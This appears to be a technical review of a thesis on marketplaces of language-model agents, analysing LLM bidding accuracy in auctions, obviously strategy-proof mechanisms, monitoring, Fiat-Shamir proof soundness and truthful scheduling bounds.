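T is the number of decision points, σ is how much prompts shift the valuation, and δ is the smallest margin by which honesty beats a deviation. The bound on ε₂ uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with standard deviation σ strays from its mean by δ or more with probability at most σ²/δ². Summing this bound over all decisions gives the factor T.

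For a marketplace, Guo assumes at most 10 decisions and a ratio σ/δ of at most 0.05, which limits ε₂ to 0.025. But Guo measured an ε₂ of 0.031 for Llama-3-70B and 0.027 for Mixtral-8x22B, so these assumptions don't fit two of the four models in the thesis. For GPT-4, the formula gives 0.138 + 0.025 = 0.163, slightly more than Guo's stated bound of 0.157.

A larger gap is that the theorem multiplies preference reversals, but not reasoning errors, by T. If GPT-4 had an independent 13.8% chance of a reasoning error at each decision, it would have a 77% chance of making at least one error over ten decisions. The theorem therefore needs ε₁ to be the error rate for a whole auction, which an error rate from GTBench games doesn't provide.

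The bound can also be uninformative, even for the clock auction, the textbook example of an OSP mechanism. A bidder who stays at a price of 30 may end up with zero, and a bidder who leaves gets exactly zero. The margin δ between the worst result of honesty and the best result of deviating is therefore zero, so σ²/δ² has no finite value. A useful bound would have to measure the margin in some other way.

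The posted-price mechanism that Guo builds to apply the theorem has a more basic problem. It is supposed to elicit each agent's competence, but it uses that competence to decide which task to offer and at what price. The pricing formula can also make accepting a task unprofitable. For a task of value V, it charges V times the best competitor's competence divided by the agent's own. An agent with competence 0.9 whose best competitor has 0.85 would pay about 0.94V for a task that brings it 0.9V.

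### How language models bid

Auction experiments give a better idea of how well incentives work on language models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, published in August 2026, three agents running the same model bid for one item in a sealed VCG auction. The agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, so the agent with the highest value should have won and paid 65. In 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, the consistently honest bidder mentioned earlier, the winning bid was always exactly 90. In 30 trials with the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the winning bid was exactly 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100.

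The right agent still won every time. This isn't surprising, because the values were so far apart that even a bid of 75 beats an honest runner-up at 65. Some of those bids would have lost if the runner-up had valued the item at 85. The experiment shows that models differ in how exactly they follow the honest strategy, but it doesn't show how much value a market loses as a result. It also covered only two models, both from the Llama family.

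The September 2026 version of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five models. Three bidders running the same model received random values and were told to maximise expected profit. The table shows how far the bids were from the honest bids on average, as a percentage of the average honest bid. In the last two columns, the bidders' values had a common component, so the values tended to be high or low together. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments.

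| Bidder | Sealed second-price, independent values | Sealed second-price, related values | Ascending clock, related values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 8.0% | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 1.4% | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 53.1% | too few bids |

GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost exactly its true value in the sealed auctions. An ordinary strategy-proof auction seems enough for a model like this, and newer models probably do at least as well in auctions this simple. In the clock auction, however, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids from it.

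The clock brought average bids closer to the honest value in all four of the older, weaker models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Gemma 3 27B underbid by an average of $5.30 in the sealed auction and $0.30 with the clock. For GPT-4o, the figures were $3.30 and $0.50. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and a further group of more capable models already bid close to the honest value.

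The models' written plans suggest that they underbid to keep a profit margin. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value. That makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not when it pays the second-highest bid.

A better explanation of the rules can partly correct this mistake without a new mechanism. When Zhu and colleagues added a short reminder that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. Both reductions were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but not at the 5% level after correcting for all twenty prompts in the study.

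OSP does not guarantee honesty either. Zhu and colleagues also tested an OSP procedure for assigning students to schools, which asks each student yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given school is their favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions (8.2%).

The harm from these errors depends on how they differ between bidders. If every bidder underbids by 10%, the same bidder wins and only the price changes. The market loses value when a bidder who values the job less wins because it bids more accurately. If a Llama-3-8B agent values a job at 60 and bids 45% of that, or 27, it would lose to a GPT-5-mini agent that truthfully bids its value of 40, and the market would lose 20 in value. Neither *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* nor Shah and colleagues put different models in the same auction, although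 a real marketplace would probably contain many.

Bidders in the experiments also know exactly what the item is worth to them. An agent that bids for a repair job has to estimate its own chance of success, and an OSP mechanism cannot correct the forecasting errors that Fradkin and Krishnan found.

### What obvious honesty costs

Ferraioli and Ventre show that some good outcomes are impossible under any OSP mechanism, even if every agent behaves perfectly. Their results cover deterministic mechanisms, which never make random choices. A designer who chooses an OSP mechanism as a precaution against weak models may therefore have to accept a worse outcome.

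The first problem is scheduling jobs on machines. Each owner privately knows how long its machine takes per unit of work, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Ordinary strategy-proof mechanisms can get as close to the best schedule as the designer likes. But if owners must never lose by taking part honestly, no obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism can guarantee a finishing time better than twice the optimum.

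The proof uses only two machines and two equal jobs. If a mechanism always finishes within k times the shortest possible time, where k is less than 2, it must give each machine one job whenever both are equally fast. Because the mechanism is strategy-proof, a machine that gets one job must receive a payment equal to the longest time it could have declared without losing that job. The guarantee on the finishing time puts this payment between 2/k and 2k times the other machine's declared time.

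Now take a machine that needs 1 hour per job, and suppose the mechanism asks it to distinguish itself from a machine that needs 5. If time is its only cost, it faces these possibilities:

- If it is honest, the other machine may turn out to be fast too. It then does one job for a payment of less than 4 and earns less than 3.
- If it claims to need 5 hours, the other machine may turn out to be slow. It then does one job for a payment of more than 5 and earns more than 4.

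OSP requires that the best result of lying be no better than the worst result of honesty. This mechanism fails that test, even though lying doesn't help against any particular competitor, because the higher payment comes from facing a slower one. No mechanism with k below 2 can meet the requirement.

The loss is much greater in the other problem that Ferraioli and Ventre study. A town with n residents along a street wants to build a facility where their total distance from it is smallest. The best site is the median of the residents' locations, with half of them on each side. If the residents report their locations and the town builds at the median of the reports, no resident can gain by lying.

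However, the median rule is not OSP. An honest resident may end up far from the facility because everyone else lives far away, while a resident who lies may end up close to it because everyone else lives nearby. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that no OSP mechanism without additional checks can guarantee a total distance better than n − 1 times the optimum, even if it pays or charges residents.

A rule that lets one resident choose the site already achieves n − 1. If 100 residents live at one end of the street and the resident who chooses lives at the other, the total distance is 100 street lengths, compared with one at the best site. So without further checks, no OSP mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee than letting one resident choose.

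Guo's bound for a market with both safeguards omits these losses. It counts only misreports and undetected substitutions, and it assumes that an OSP mechanism finds the best assignment when everyone is honest. This holds for a single item, but Ferraioli and Ventre mention an earlier lower bound for OSP auctions of several items that applies even when a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items. Guo's market also adds up the values of separate tasks, so the mechanism could well lose value there even with honest agents and perfect proofs.

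### Why monitoring restores the best outcome

Ferraioli and Ventre then add a check that they call monitoring, which makes an agent that exaggerates its cost actually bear the exaggerated cost. If a machine needs 1 hour but declares 5, the mechanism can keep it idle for the other 4 or charge it for the difference. An employee who has to submit receipts for the expenses she declared faces a similar check. An agent's total cost becomes

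max(true cost, declared cost) − payment.

With this check, a very simple payment rule is enough. The mechanism pays each agent exactly the cost it declared:

- An honest agent's payment equals its cost, so it ends up with zero.
- An agent that overstates its cost receives more but has to bear the larger cost, so it also ends up with zero.
- An agent that understates its cost receives too little and may make a loss.

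None of this depends on what the other agents do, so the best result of lying is never better than the worst result of honesty. The mechanism is therefore obviously strategy-proof (OSP). It also works with any method of choosing the outcome, including one that finds the best schedule or site.

The facility problem shows how payments and monitoring depend on each other. These are the best guarantees that an OSP mechanism can give, as a multiple of the lowest possible total distance:

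| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Without payments | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| With payments | n − 1 | 1 |

Payments and monitoring are both necessary here, and together they are sufficient. This result is cleaner than the marketplace theorem, but it depends on requiring OSP. If the residents can recognise that an ordinary strategy-proof rule is safe, the median rule finds the best site without payments or monitoring. A mechanism can therefore need monitoring because its participants reason poorly, even when reporting truthfully is already in their interest.

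Monitoring also addresses a different problem from the proofs in Guo's market. It deters false reports about cost, while no agent in Ferraioli and Ventre's model does bad work. Monitoring might also discourage computation substitution, because an agent that has to bear its full declared cost saves nothing by running a cheaper model. But this works only if the client controls what the agent does with the time it saves. A company that sells model inference over the internet could delay its answer to look busy while its hardware served another customer.

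The incentive to be honest is also weak. Honest agents and agents that overstate their costs both end up with a payoff of zero, so an agent has no reason to be honest except that it was instructed to be. A language model that habitually adds a safety margin to its estimates would lose nothing by doing so. But if an agent overstates its cost, the mechanism may give its jobs to a slower machine, and any enforced idle time is wasted.

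The payments can be large, too. For towns that cannot afford to pay residents, Ferraioli and Ventre design a version that charges residents instead. Each honest resident's fee plus distance from the facility equals the length of the whole street, even if the facility is next door. A refined version lowers some fees, but almost half of the residents still face that same total. They prove that no optimal OSP mechanism in which residents directly report their locations can charge less across the board without paying somebody.

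## The random oracle assumption and what rests on it

Monitoring is hard to apply to model inference sold over the internet, so Guo's marketplace relies on cryptographic proofs that the provider ran the promised computation. In the bound for a market with both safeguards, Guo uses the random oracle model to argue that false bids and forged proofs occur independently of each other, and to show that forged proofs are extremely rare. Of these, the bound needs only the second, which may not hold with a real hash function.

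### A proof in which the client picks the challenges

In an interactive proof, a client checks a long computation by asking the provider a few random questions about it. The sumcheck protocol is a small example and a building block of larger proof systems, including Collapse, from Guo's thesis.

Suppose a provider claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y add up to 9 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. A client could easily add four numbers, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion numbers to add. To keep the numbers small, both sides replace every result with its remainder after division by 101.

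1. The provider adds up the values of g over y only and leaves x open. This gives the line 7X + 1, which it sends to the client.
2. The client checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. They are 1 and 8, so they do. The client then picks a random challenge for x, say 5, where the line has the value 36.
3. The provider now has to show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 36. It sends the line 16Y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26.
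4. The client picks a random challenge for y, say 7. It computes g(5, 7) itself and compares the result with the second line at 7. Both are 122, which leaves a remainder of 21, so the client accepts.

Now suppose the provider claims a total of 10. It can't send 7X + 1, because the client would see that the values add up to 9. It has to send a different line, and two different lines cross at most once. If the client's challenge is the crossing point, the provider's next claim is true and it can finish honestly. Otherwise, it has to lie again in the next round. It has two chances of at most 1 in 101 each, so it succeeds with a probability of at most 2/101. Real systems often use about 2¹²⁸ possible challenges instead of 101, which makes a lucky challenge extremely unlikely.

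The provider can choose where its false line crosses the true one. If it knew the first challenge would be 5, it could send 63X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 87, which add up to 111 and leave the required remainder of 10. At 5 the false line has the value 339, which leaves a remainder of 36, the same as the true line, so the client would never notice. The challenges can be public, but the provider has to send each line before it learns the next challenge.

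The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, extends this method to whole computations. It arranges a computation as a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. A sumcheck ties the values in each layer to those in the next, as Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues explain in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (2025). The client starts with a claim about the output and ends with a claim about the input, which it can check.

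### Replacing the client with a hash function

An interactive proof requires the client to stay online and answer every message. The Fiat-Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, removes this requirement. The provider computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function H to everything it would have sent so far. In the example, the challenge for x would be H(g, 10, first line), and the challenge for y would come from the same data plus the second line. The provider sends all its messages at once, and the client recomputes the hashes.

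The provider generates its own challenge by hashing its line, so it can't fix the challenge first and then fit the line to it. Suppose it wants the lines to cross at 5 and tries 63X + 24. The hash of that line might be 71. If it changes the line to move the crossing to 71, the hash changes too. As long as nobody can predict the hash without computing it, the provider is in nearly the same position as when it faced a live client.

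The random oracle model turns this intuition into a proof. It treats H as a function whose outputs are chosen at random. Everyone can query it, and the same input always gives the same output, but nobody can learn anything about an output except by querying it. No such function exists in practice, as the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) acknowledges. A table of random 256-bit outputs for every 256-bit input would take 2²⁶⁴ bits. Developers instead use an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 and hope the security proof carries over.

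Even with a perfect random oracle, the provider gains one advantage over dealing with a live client, who would notice a failed attempt. It can test false lines against the hash function in private and send only one that works. In the example, it could test all hundred or so suitable lines and would find one that works more often than not. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges and 2⁶⁰ attempts, its chance of success is only about 2⁻⁶⁸.

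Protocols with many rounds need more care. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) gives a general result that an attacker who forges a k-round proof with probability p after q hash queries can be turned into one who fools a live client with probability p/qᵏ. For 30 rounds and 2⁶⁰ queries, the divisor is 2¹⁸⁰⁰, so even a very secure interactive protocol would guarantee nothing after the transformation. Sumcheck avoids this problem because a false claim has only a tiny chance of becoming true in any single round, so retries weaken the guarantee by a factor of roughly q, however many rounds there are.

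The hash also has to cover everything. If it left out g, a provider could write both lines first, compute both challenges and then choose a g that passes the final check but has the wrong total. Developers have made this kind of mistake in real systems. Guo designed Collapse to prevent it by including a record of all earlier steps in each new one. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for the internet's Crypto Forum, describes a general procedure that feeds every message into a running state and draws the challenges from it. Standardizing the procedure should prevent omissions, but it can't make a hash function truly random.

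### The bound does not need independence

Guo's bound for both safeguards adds the probability of a false bid to the probability of a forged proof. To justify this, Guo argues in Proposition 5.21 that the two errors are independent in the random oracle model, apart from a negligible term.

Addition doesn't require independence. Let M be the event that at least one agent misreports, and F the event that at least one forged proof passes. Then

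Pr[M or F] = Pr[M] + Pr[F] − Pr[M and F] ≤ Pr[M] + Pr[F].

This inequality, the union bound, holds however the events are related. Suppose Pr[M] is 0.16 and Pr[F] is 0.01, a value set high to make the effect visible. The bound on the probability of at least one error is then 0.17. The actual probability is 0.17 if the errors never coincide, 0.1684 if they are independent, and 0.16 if only agents that also misreport forge proofs.

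Guo remarks that the sum ε + e^−κ comes from the random oracle assumption, and that without independence, an agent that coordinated its false bids with its forgeries would cause a loss of order ε. But a loss of order ε is no worse than that sum. The repaired theorem doesn't need independence, because the expected numbers of spoiled tasks add up whether or not the same agents commit both errors.

Independent challenges don't make an agent's decisions independent either. Suppose an agent misreports in 16% of cases and attempts a forgery in exactly those cases. If an attempt succeeds with probability f, both errors occur with probability 0.16f. Under independence, the probability would be 0.16 × 0.16f, or about 0.026f. Guo claims that the product formula still holds when agents coordinate their cheating. It does, but only because f is so small that the difference counts as negligible. The formula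 would hold for any event with a negligible probability, with or without a random oracle.

The appendix gives another argument for independence, which assumes that the agents' computations never query the hash function. But a provider has to query it to build a Fiat-Shamir proof.

Guo then tries to drop the random oracle in Lemma 5.22. The lemma uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the probability of both errors is at most √(Pr[M] · Pr[F]). If we omit the numbers of agents and tasks, as Guo does, this bound is √ε · e^(−κ/2). Guo replaces it with ε · e^(−κ/2) on the grounds that √ε is at most 1. But √ε is larger than ε for any ε between 0 and 1. When ε = 0.16, for example, √ε = 0.4, so the stated bound is too small by a factor of 2.5.

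At κ = 128 this mistake has no practical effect, since both values are below 10⁻²⁸. The term is also unnecessary, because the probability of both errors occurring can't exceed the probability of a forgery, which already gives a much smaller bound, and the formula for "M or F" subtracts the overlap.

The lemma has a more serious flaw. To bound Pr[F], Guo uses the soundness theorem for Collapse, which the thesis proves only in the random oracle model. The lemma therefore still relies on the random oracle assumption in the one place where it matters, so Guo's conclusion that moving to a real hash function is "numerically free" does not follow.

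### How likely a forged proof is

A proof system's soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes its check. For Collapse, Guo bounds it by

(d + 1) · 2^−κ + q · 2^(−κ/2),

where d is the number of layers in the neural network, κ is the length of the hash in bits, and q is the number of hash queries a cheating provider makes. The first term covers the layer-by-layer checks. The second covers collisions, which are two inputs with the same hash. Collapse uses hashes to make the provider commit to each layer's output, and a provider with a suitable collision could later swap one output for another.

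The thesis puts the error at no more than 2⁻⁶⁰ for κ = 128 and q up to 2⁶⁰. The first term is tiny, but the second is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. With a 128-bit hash, the formula stays below 2⁻⁶⁰ only if the provider makes fewer than 16 queries. An honest provider would need more than that for a 32-layer network, since each layer has its own challenge.

A longer hash solves the problem:

| Hash length | Guo's bound after 2⁶⁰ queries | Usual estimate of the chance of a collision |
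|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2⁻⁴ (1/16) | 2⁻⁹ (1/512) |
| 256 bits | 2⁻⁶⁸ | 2⁻¹³⁷ |

The last column uses the standard birthday estimate, q²/2^(κ+1), which is lower than Guo's bound at both lengths.

The weak bound of 1/16 means only that the proof doesn't rule out a forger who succeeds one time in 16, and such a forger may not exist. Even if a provider finds a collision, the collision is useful for cheating only if it is between two layer outputs that help the provider cheat.

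The work is also considerable. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second would take about 36 years to compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, and a thousand such machines would take about two weeks. No provider would do this to save part of a cent on one job. It might be worthwhile for a very valuable job, or if the provider could reuse one collision for many jobs.

A forgery probability of 2⁻⁶⁸ is too high for the marketplace theorem, though, since Guo puts it at 2⁻¹²⁸ there. The hash would need about 376 bits for Guo's formula to give 2⁻¹²⁸ after 2⁶⁰ queries. The difference hardly matters in practice, because even at 2⁻⁶⁸, false bids cause far larger losses than forgeries.

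All of these figures assume a random oracle. Some researchers avoid the assumption by limiting their claims to interactive proofs. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves a GKR protocol sound when the challenges are uniformly random, and a computer has checked the core of the argument. The paper explicitly makes no security claim about the non-interactive version that its software runs.

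### Where real hash functions fall short

A random function has no short description, but every real hash function has one, namely its own code. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 2000) uses this difference to construct schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. In outline, such a scheme reveals its secret to anyone who supplies a short program that predicts the hash. No such program exists for a random oracle, but an attacker can supply the code of a real hash function.

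*On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2003) shows the same problem in the Fiat-Shamir transformation. It constructs three-message identification schemes that are secure when the two sides interact but produce insecure digital signatures after the transformation, whichever hash function the designer chooses.

These schemes were built to fail, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) made it harder to believe that ordinary protocols are safe. Their paper, *How to Prove False Statements*, breaks a standard proof system that combines GKR with a commitment to the provider's private input. For every choice of hash function, they construct a circuit and a false statement about its output that the client always accepts. The attack works even if the hash covers the whole transcript, so the safeguards against omissions do not prevent it.

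In the sumcheck example, a cheating provider has to decide where the lines cross before it learns the challenge. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid this constraint by making the circuit compute the challenge and then produce an output that differs from the claimed one but passes the check at exactly that challenge. Because the challenge depends on the circuit, they avoid circularity by giving the circuit a short fingerprint of itself as a private input.

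They also show that an attacker can add such a back door to almost any circuit without changing what it computes, so a client who tested the circuit would find nothing wrong. Yet the attacker can prove that the circuit produced an output the attacker chose. The security of the proof therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

The attack has several conditions:

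- In its most practical form, the attacker chooses or alters the circuit after learning which hash function and commitment scheme the system uses. Versions with a fixed circuit exist, but they need either a very deep circuit or extra assumptions about the commitment scheme.
- The circuit has enough layers to compute both the hash function and the commitment.
- The provider does not commit to the intermediate results of the computation. GKR is efficient partly because it skips this step.

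In a market for AI work, it therefore matters who writes the circuit. A client that translates a public model into a circuit itself gives the provider no chance to add a back door. But if the provider sells its own secret model and supplies the circuit, the client would have to inspect the circuit or trust whoever produced it.

Guo's thesis does not discuss this attack. The attack may not carry over to Collapse, which commits to the output of every layer. Khovratovich and colleagues can't attack protocols with such countermeasures, but they warn that the security of those protocols is an open question.

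Experts disagree about how much the result matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory, but he says the situations it attacks are still highly contrived and doesn't expect it to lead to real-world attacks. Khovratovich and colleagues note that circuits often compute hash functions for legitimate reasons, such as when one proof verifies another. They also name a deployed system, Expander, that uses this type of proof.

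### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Polyhedra, the company that develops Expander, changed its software after Khovratovich and colleagues reported the attack. The changes follow their suggestion to ensure that the circuit can't compute the hash function. A designer can do this by using a more complicated hash function, or by making the provider commit to some intermediate results, which leaves fewer layers between commitments.

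*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) calls this approach impractical in general because designers want simple hash functions and large circuits. That objection seems especially strong for neural networks, whose circuits are enormous.

Their alternative puts a puzzle between each message and its challenge. The provider hashes its message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. The puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, so the circuit can no longer predict the challenge. The client only has to check the solution, which is quick. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would be unsuitable because a lucky guess can solve it immediately.

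Arnon and Yogev prove their method secure in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. The ordinary Fiat-Shamir transformation fails in that model, so the model is a more realistic test than the usual one. The proof covers only three-message protocols, and GKR has many more messages. They explain how the method would block the known attack on GKR but leave a formal analysis of longer protocols to future work. They also caution that an attacker might exploit weaknesses of a real hash function that their model doesn't capture.

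Cascudo and colleagues reviewed Google's Longfellow, which also uses GKR, and concluded that its measures against the recent attacks are adequate. In Longfellow, the provider commits to its private input and to a masked version of its GKR messages, and then proves that a GKR client would have accepted them. The review covers the theory and leaves the code to a separate audit. The review has "independent" in its title, but three of its four authors work for Ligero, a company that shares its name with a proof system inside Longfellow, and the fourth is Yogev.

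Another line of research avoids random oracles. For certain protocols, cryptographers have built hash functions that make the Fiat-Shamir transformation secure under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of particular mathematical problems. Khovratovich and colleagues note that this work mostly covers computations without private inputs. That could include running a public model on a client's own data, but not running a provider's secret model. Arnon and Yogev write that these constructions are often too inefficient to use.

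### What each way of checking assumes

Non-interactive proofs are only one way to stop substitution. If the client is online, an interactive proof can do this without a random oracle, and the provider can't retry in private.

The extra messages need not take long. A sum over ℓ variables takes ℓ rounds, according to ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*. A layer with 4,096 values has 12 variables, so 32 layers would take 384 rounds, or about 19 seconds at 50 milliseconds per round. A real language model's circuit has more layers, but the delay could still be short compared with the 22 minutes Guo estimates for a verified run of a seven-billion-parameter model.

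However, an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the challenges. An outsider who sees the messages later can't tell whether the client and the provider agreed on the challenges beforehand. In Guo's compliance assistant, auditors need a record they can check long after the decision, so a non-interactive proof suits them better.

A client can also do without mathematical proofs and re-run some or all of the jobs. In a dispute system, the provider posts its result and others have a fixed time to object. The two sides then narrow their disagreement down to one small step, which a referee re-runs. With trusted hardware, a chip signs a statement about which program it ran. These methods replace the random oracle with assumptions about people, machines and manufacturers:

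| Method | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof with the client's own randomness | The provider can't predict the challenges. If the model is secret, the provider also can't change it after committing to it. | A faulty random number generator makes the challenges predictable. |
| Non-interactive proof | The hash function works as well as a random oracle for this protocol and circuit, and it covers the whole transcript. | The provider supplies a circuit with a back door. |
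| Re-execution | The checker has the promised model, and honest runs give matching outputs. If the client checks only a sample, the provider can't predict which jobs are in it. | Small differences between chips look like cheating or hide it. |
| Disputes with one honest party | At least one honest party has the data, re-runs the job and objects in time, and the referee follows the rules. | Nobody checks, because checking costs more than it pays. |
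| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer keeps its signing keys safe, the chip resists tampering, and the signed program is the promised one. | An attacker extracts a key and signs false statements. |

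## Scheduling tasks on machines that may lie about their speed

All of these methods let the client check whether a provider ran the right computation. A simpler check is to time the work. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) introduced a scheduling problem in which timing makes a large difference. Computer scientists have since studied the problem with payments alone and with verification alone, so it is the oldest model in which we can compare all four combinations of the two.

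A client has several tasks and n machines that work in parallel. As in Ferraioli and Ventre's scheduling problem, each machine has a different owner, and only that owner knows its speed, but here a machine may be fast at one task and slow at another. The owners report how long their machines take on each task, and the client assigns the tasks. An owner's profit is its payment minus the time its machine works. The client wants to minimize the makespan, which is the time when the last task finishes.

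Researchers usually measure the loss in this problem as the worst-case ratio of the mechanism's makespan to the shortest possible makespan, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

Suppose owner A's machine needs 1 hour for task 1 and 2 hours for task 2, while owner B's needs 3 and 2. There are four possible schedules:

| Schedule | A works | B works | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does both tasks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
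| A does task 1, B does task 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A does task 2, B does task 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B does both tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 |

### With neither safeguard

If the client neither pays nor checks anything, each owner wants as little work as possible. A can claim 10 hours for each task, and the client will then give both tasks to B. B has the same reason to exaggerate, so the client can't learn from the reports how fast either machine is.

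No assignment rule can fix this. If there is a single task and the rule always makes honesty each owner's best choice, an owner's chance of getting the task can't depend on its own report. Otherwise, the owner would choose the report that gave it the lowest chance. When all n machines need 1 hour, at least one of them gets the task with probability 1/n or more. If that machine needs 1,000n hours instead and the others still need 1, its chance stays the same, so the expected makespan is at least 1,000 hours, although another machine could finish in one. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so the ratio of the expected makespan to the shortest possible one has no upper limit.

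### Payments without verification

Nisan and Ronen's first mechanism holds a separate second-price auction for each task, with the declared times as bids. In the example, A gets task 1 and is paid 3. Honesty is the best strategy in each auction, and a machine's total profit is the sum of its profits from the separate auctions, so the whole mechanism is strategy-proof.

This mechanism minimises the machines' total working time, which can be very different from minimising the makespan. Li (2026) gives an example in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, restated here in minutes. Ten tasks each take 60 minutes on one machine and 61 minutes on any of nine others. The auctions give all ten tasks to the first machine, which finishes after 600 minutes. With one task on each machine, all ten would be done after 61 minutes.

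However, the ratio can't exceed n. The best schedule takes at least as much total work as the auctions' schedule, so one of its n machines must do at least 1/n of the auctions' total.

Nisan and Ronen also proved that no strategy-proof mechanism without random choices can guarantee a ratio below 2. Their proof uses the fact that the price offered to an owner for each set of tasks depends only on the other owners' reports. The mechanism has to give the owner the set that earns the owner the most profit, since the owner would otherwise lie to get it.

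1. Suppose two machines each need 1 hour for each of four tasks, and the mechanism gives two tasks to each machine.
2. Now let the first machine need only 0.01 hours for each of its own two tasks and 1.01 hours for each of the others.
3. Its owner's profit from the two tasks it already has rises by 1.98, more than the profit from any other set. The mechanism therefore has to leave the assignment unchanged.
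4. The second machine still needs 2 hours. If the first machine took over one of its tasks, everything would be done after 1.03 hours.

As the changes in step 2 get smaller, the ratio approaches 2. Similar steps cover the cases where the mechanism splits the four tasks unevenly.

### The proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that n is the best possible ratio for any number of machines. The proven lower bound stayed at or below 3 for about two decades, until Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács raised it to 1 + √(n − 1), which is 4 for ten machines, in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020). They proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

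The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. One central machine competes with each of the other n − 1 machines for a different task, and each competitor needs about the same time z. For each task there is a threshold, and the central machine gets the task if its own time is below it. Christodoulou and colleagues show that for any strategy-proof mechanism with a ratio of at most n, they can choose the tasks so that two things are true:

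- The thresholds add up to at least about (n − 1)z.
- If the central machine's times are just below all the thresholds, it gets all n − 1 tasks at once.

The central machine then works for about (n − 1)z, although its competitors could finish in z by doing one task each. Christodoulou and colleagues add a task of length z that only the central machine can do. This lengthens the mechanism's schedule to about nz but leaves the best possible makespan at z.

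The second property is hard to prove because a machine that would win each task separately may not win all of them together. To find a suitable combination, Christodoulou and colleagues start with very many tasks for each pair of machines. Their result holds even with unlimited computing time, so faster computers or better algorithms can't help.

A mechanism can do somewhat better if it makes random choices. Li requires only that honesty give each owner the highest profit on average over the random draws. For seven or more machines, the best ratio is then exactly (n + 1)/2, or 5.5 for ten machines. To show that no mechanism can beat this ratio, Li uses the same pattern of tasks, where each task takes 1 hour on any machine that can do it. Li proves that a mechanism can do no better than toss a coin between the central machine and its competitor for each shared task. The central machine then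 works 1 + (n − 1)/2 hours on average.

Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, require honesty to be the best strategy even for an owner who already knows the random draws. They prove that the ratio is still more than (n − 1)/12 and design a mechanism with a ratio of about n/2. Their lower bound covers mechanisms that choose randomly from a discrete list of rules, though they expect it to hold more generally. Both papers are recent preprints. If their proofs are correct, a client without verification can't avoid a loss that grows with the number of machines.

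These are worst cases. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, earlier research found that the ratio for separate auctions is only of order log n/log log n when running times are random and meet certain independence and symmetry conditions.

### Verification without payments

*Scheduling without payments*, by Koutsoupias, considers the opposite case, in which owners receive no money but the client holds them to their reports, as in Ferraioli and Ventre's monitoring. A machine that gets the task works for its declared time or its true time, whichever is longer. This could describe departments that have to share their computers within a company.

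The client has to choose the machine randomly. If the task always went to the machine with the shortest declared time, an owner could avoid the task by declaring an enormous time, and would never have to work those hours. So even a machine with a very long declared time must sometimes get the task.

For one task and two machines with declared times t₁ ≤ t₂, Koutsoupias gives the task to the slower machine with probability t₁/(2t₂) and otherwise to the faster one. If the times are 1 and 3 hours, the faster machine gets the task with probability 5/6:

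- If the faster machine's owner is honest, it expects 5/6 of an hour of work. If it declares 2 hours, its chance falls to 2/3, but the expected work rises to 4/3 hours.
- If the slower machine's owner is honest, it expects half an hour of work. Declaring more than 3 hours doesn't help, because its chance of getting the task falls in exact proportion. If it declares 2 hours, its chance rises from 1/6 to 1/4 and the machine still needs 3 hours, so the expected work rises to 3/4 of an hour.

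The expected makespan is 5/6 + 3/6 = 4/3 hours, compared with 1 hour if the faster machine always did the task. The ratio of the two approaches 3/2 as the slower machine gets slower.

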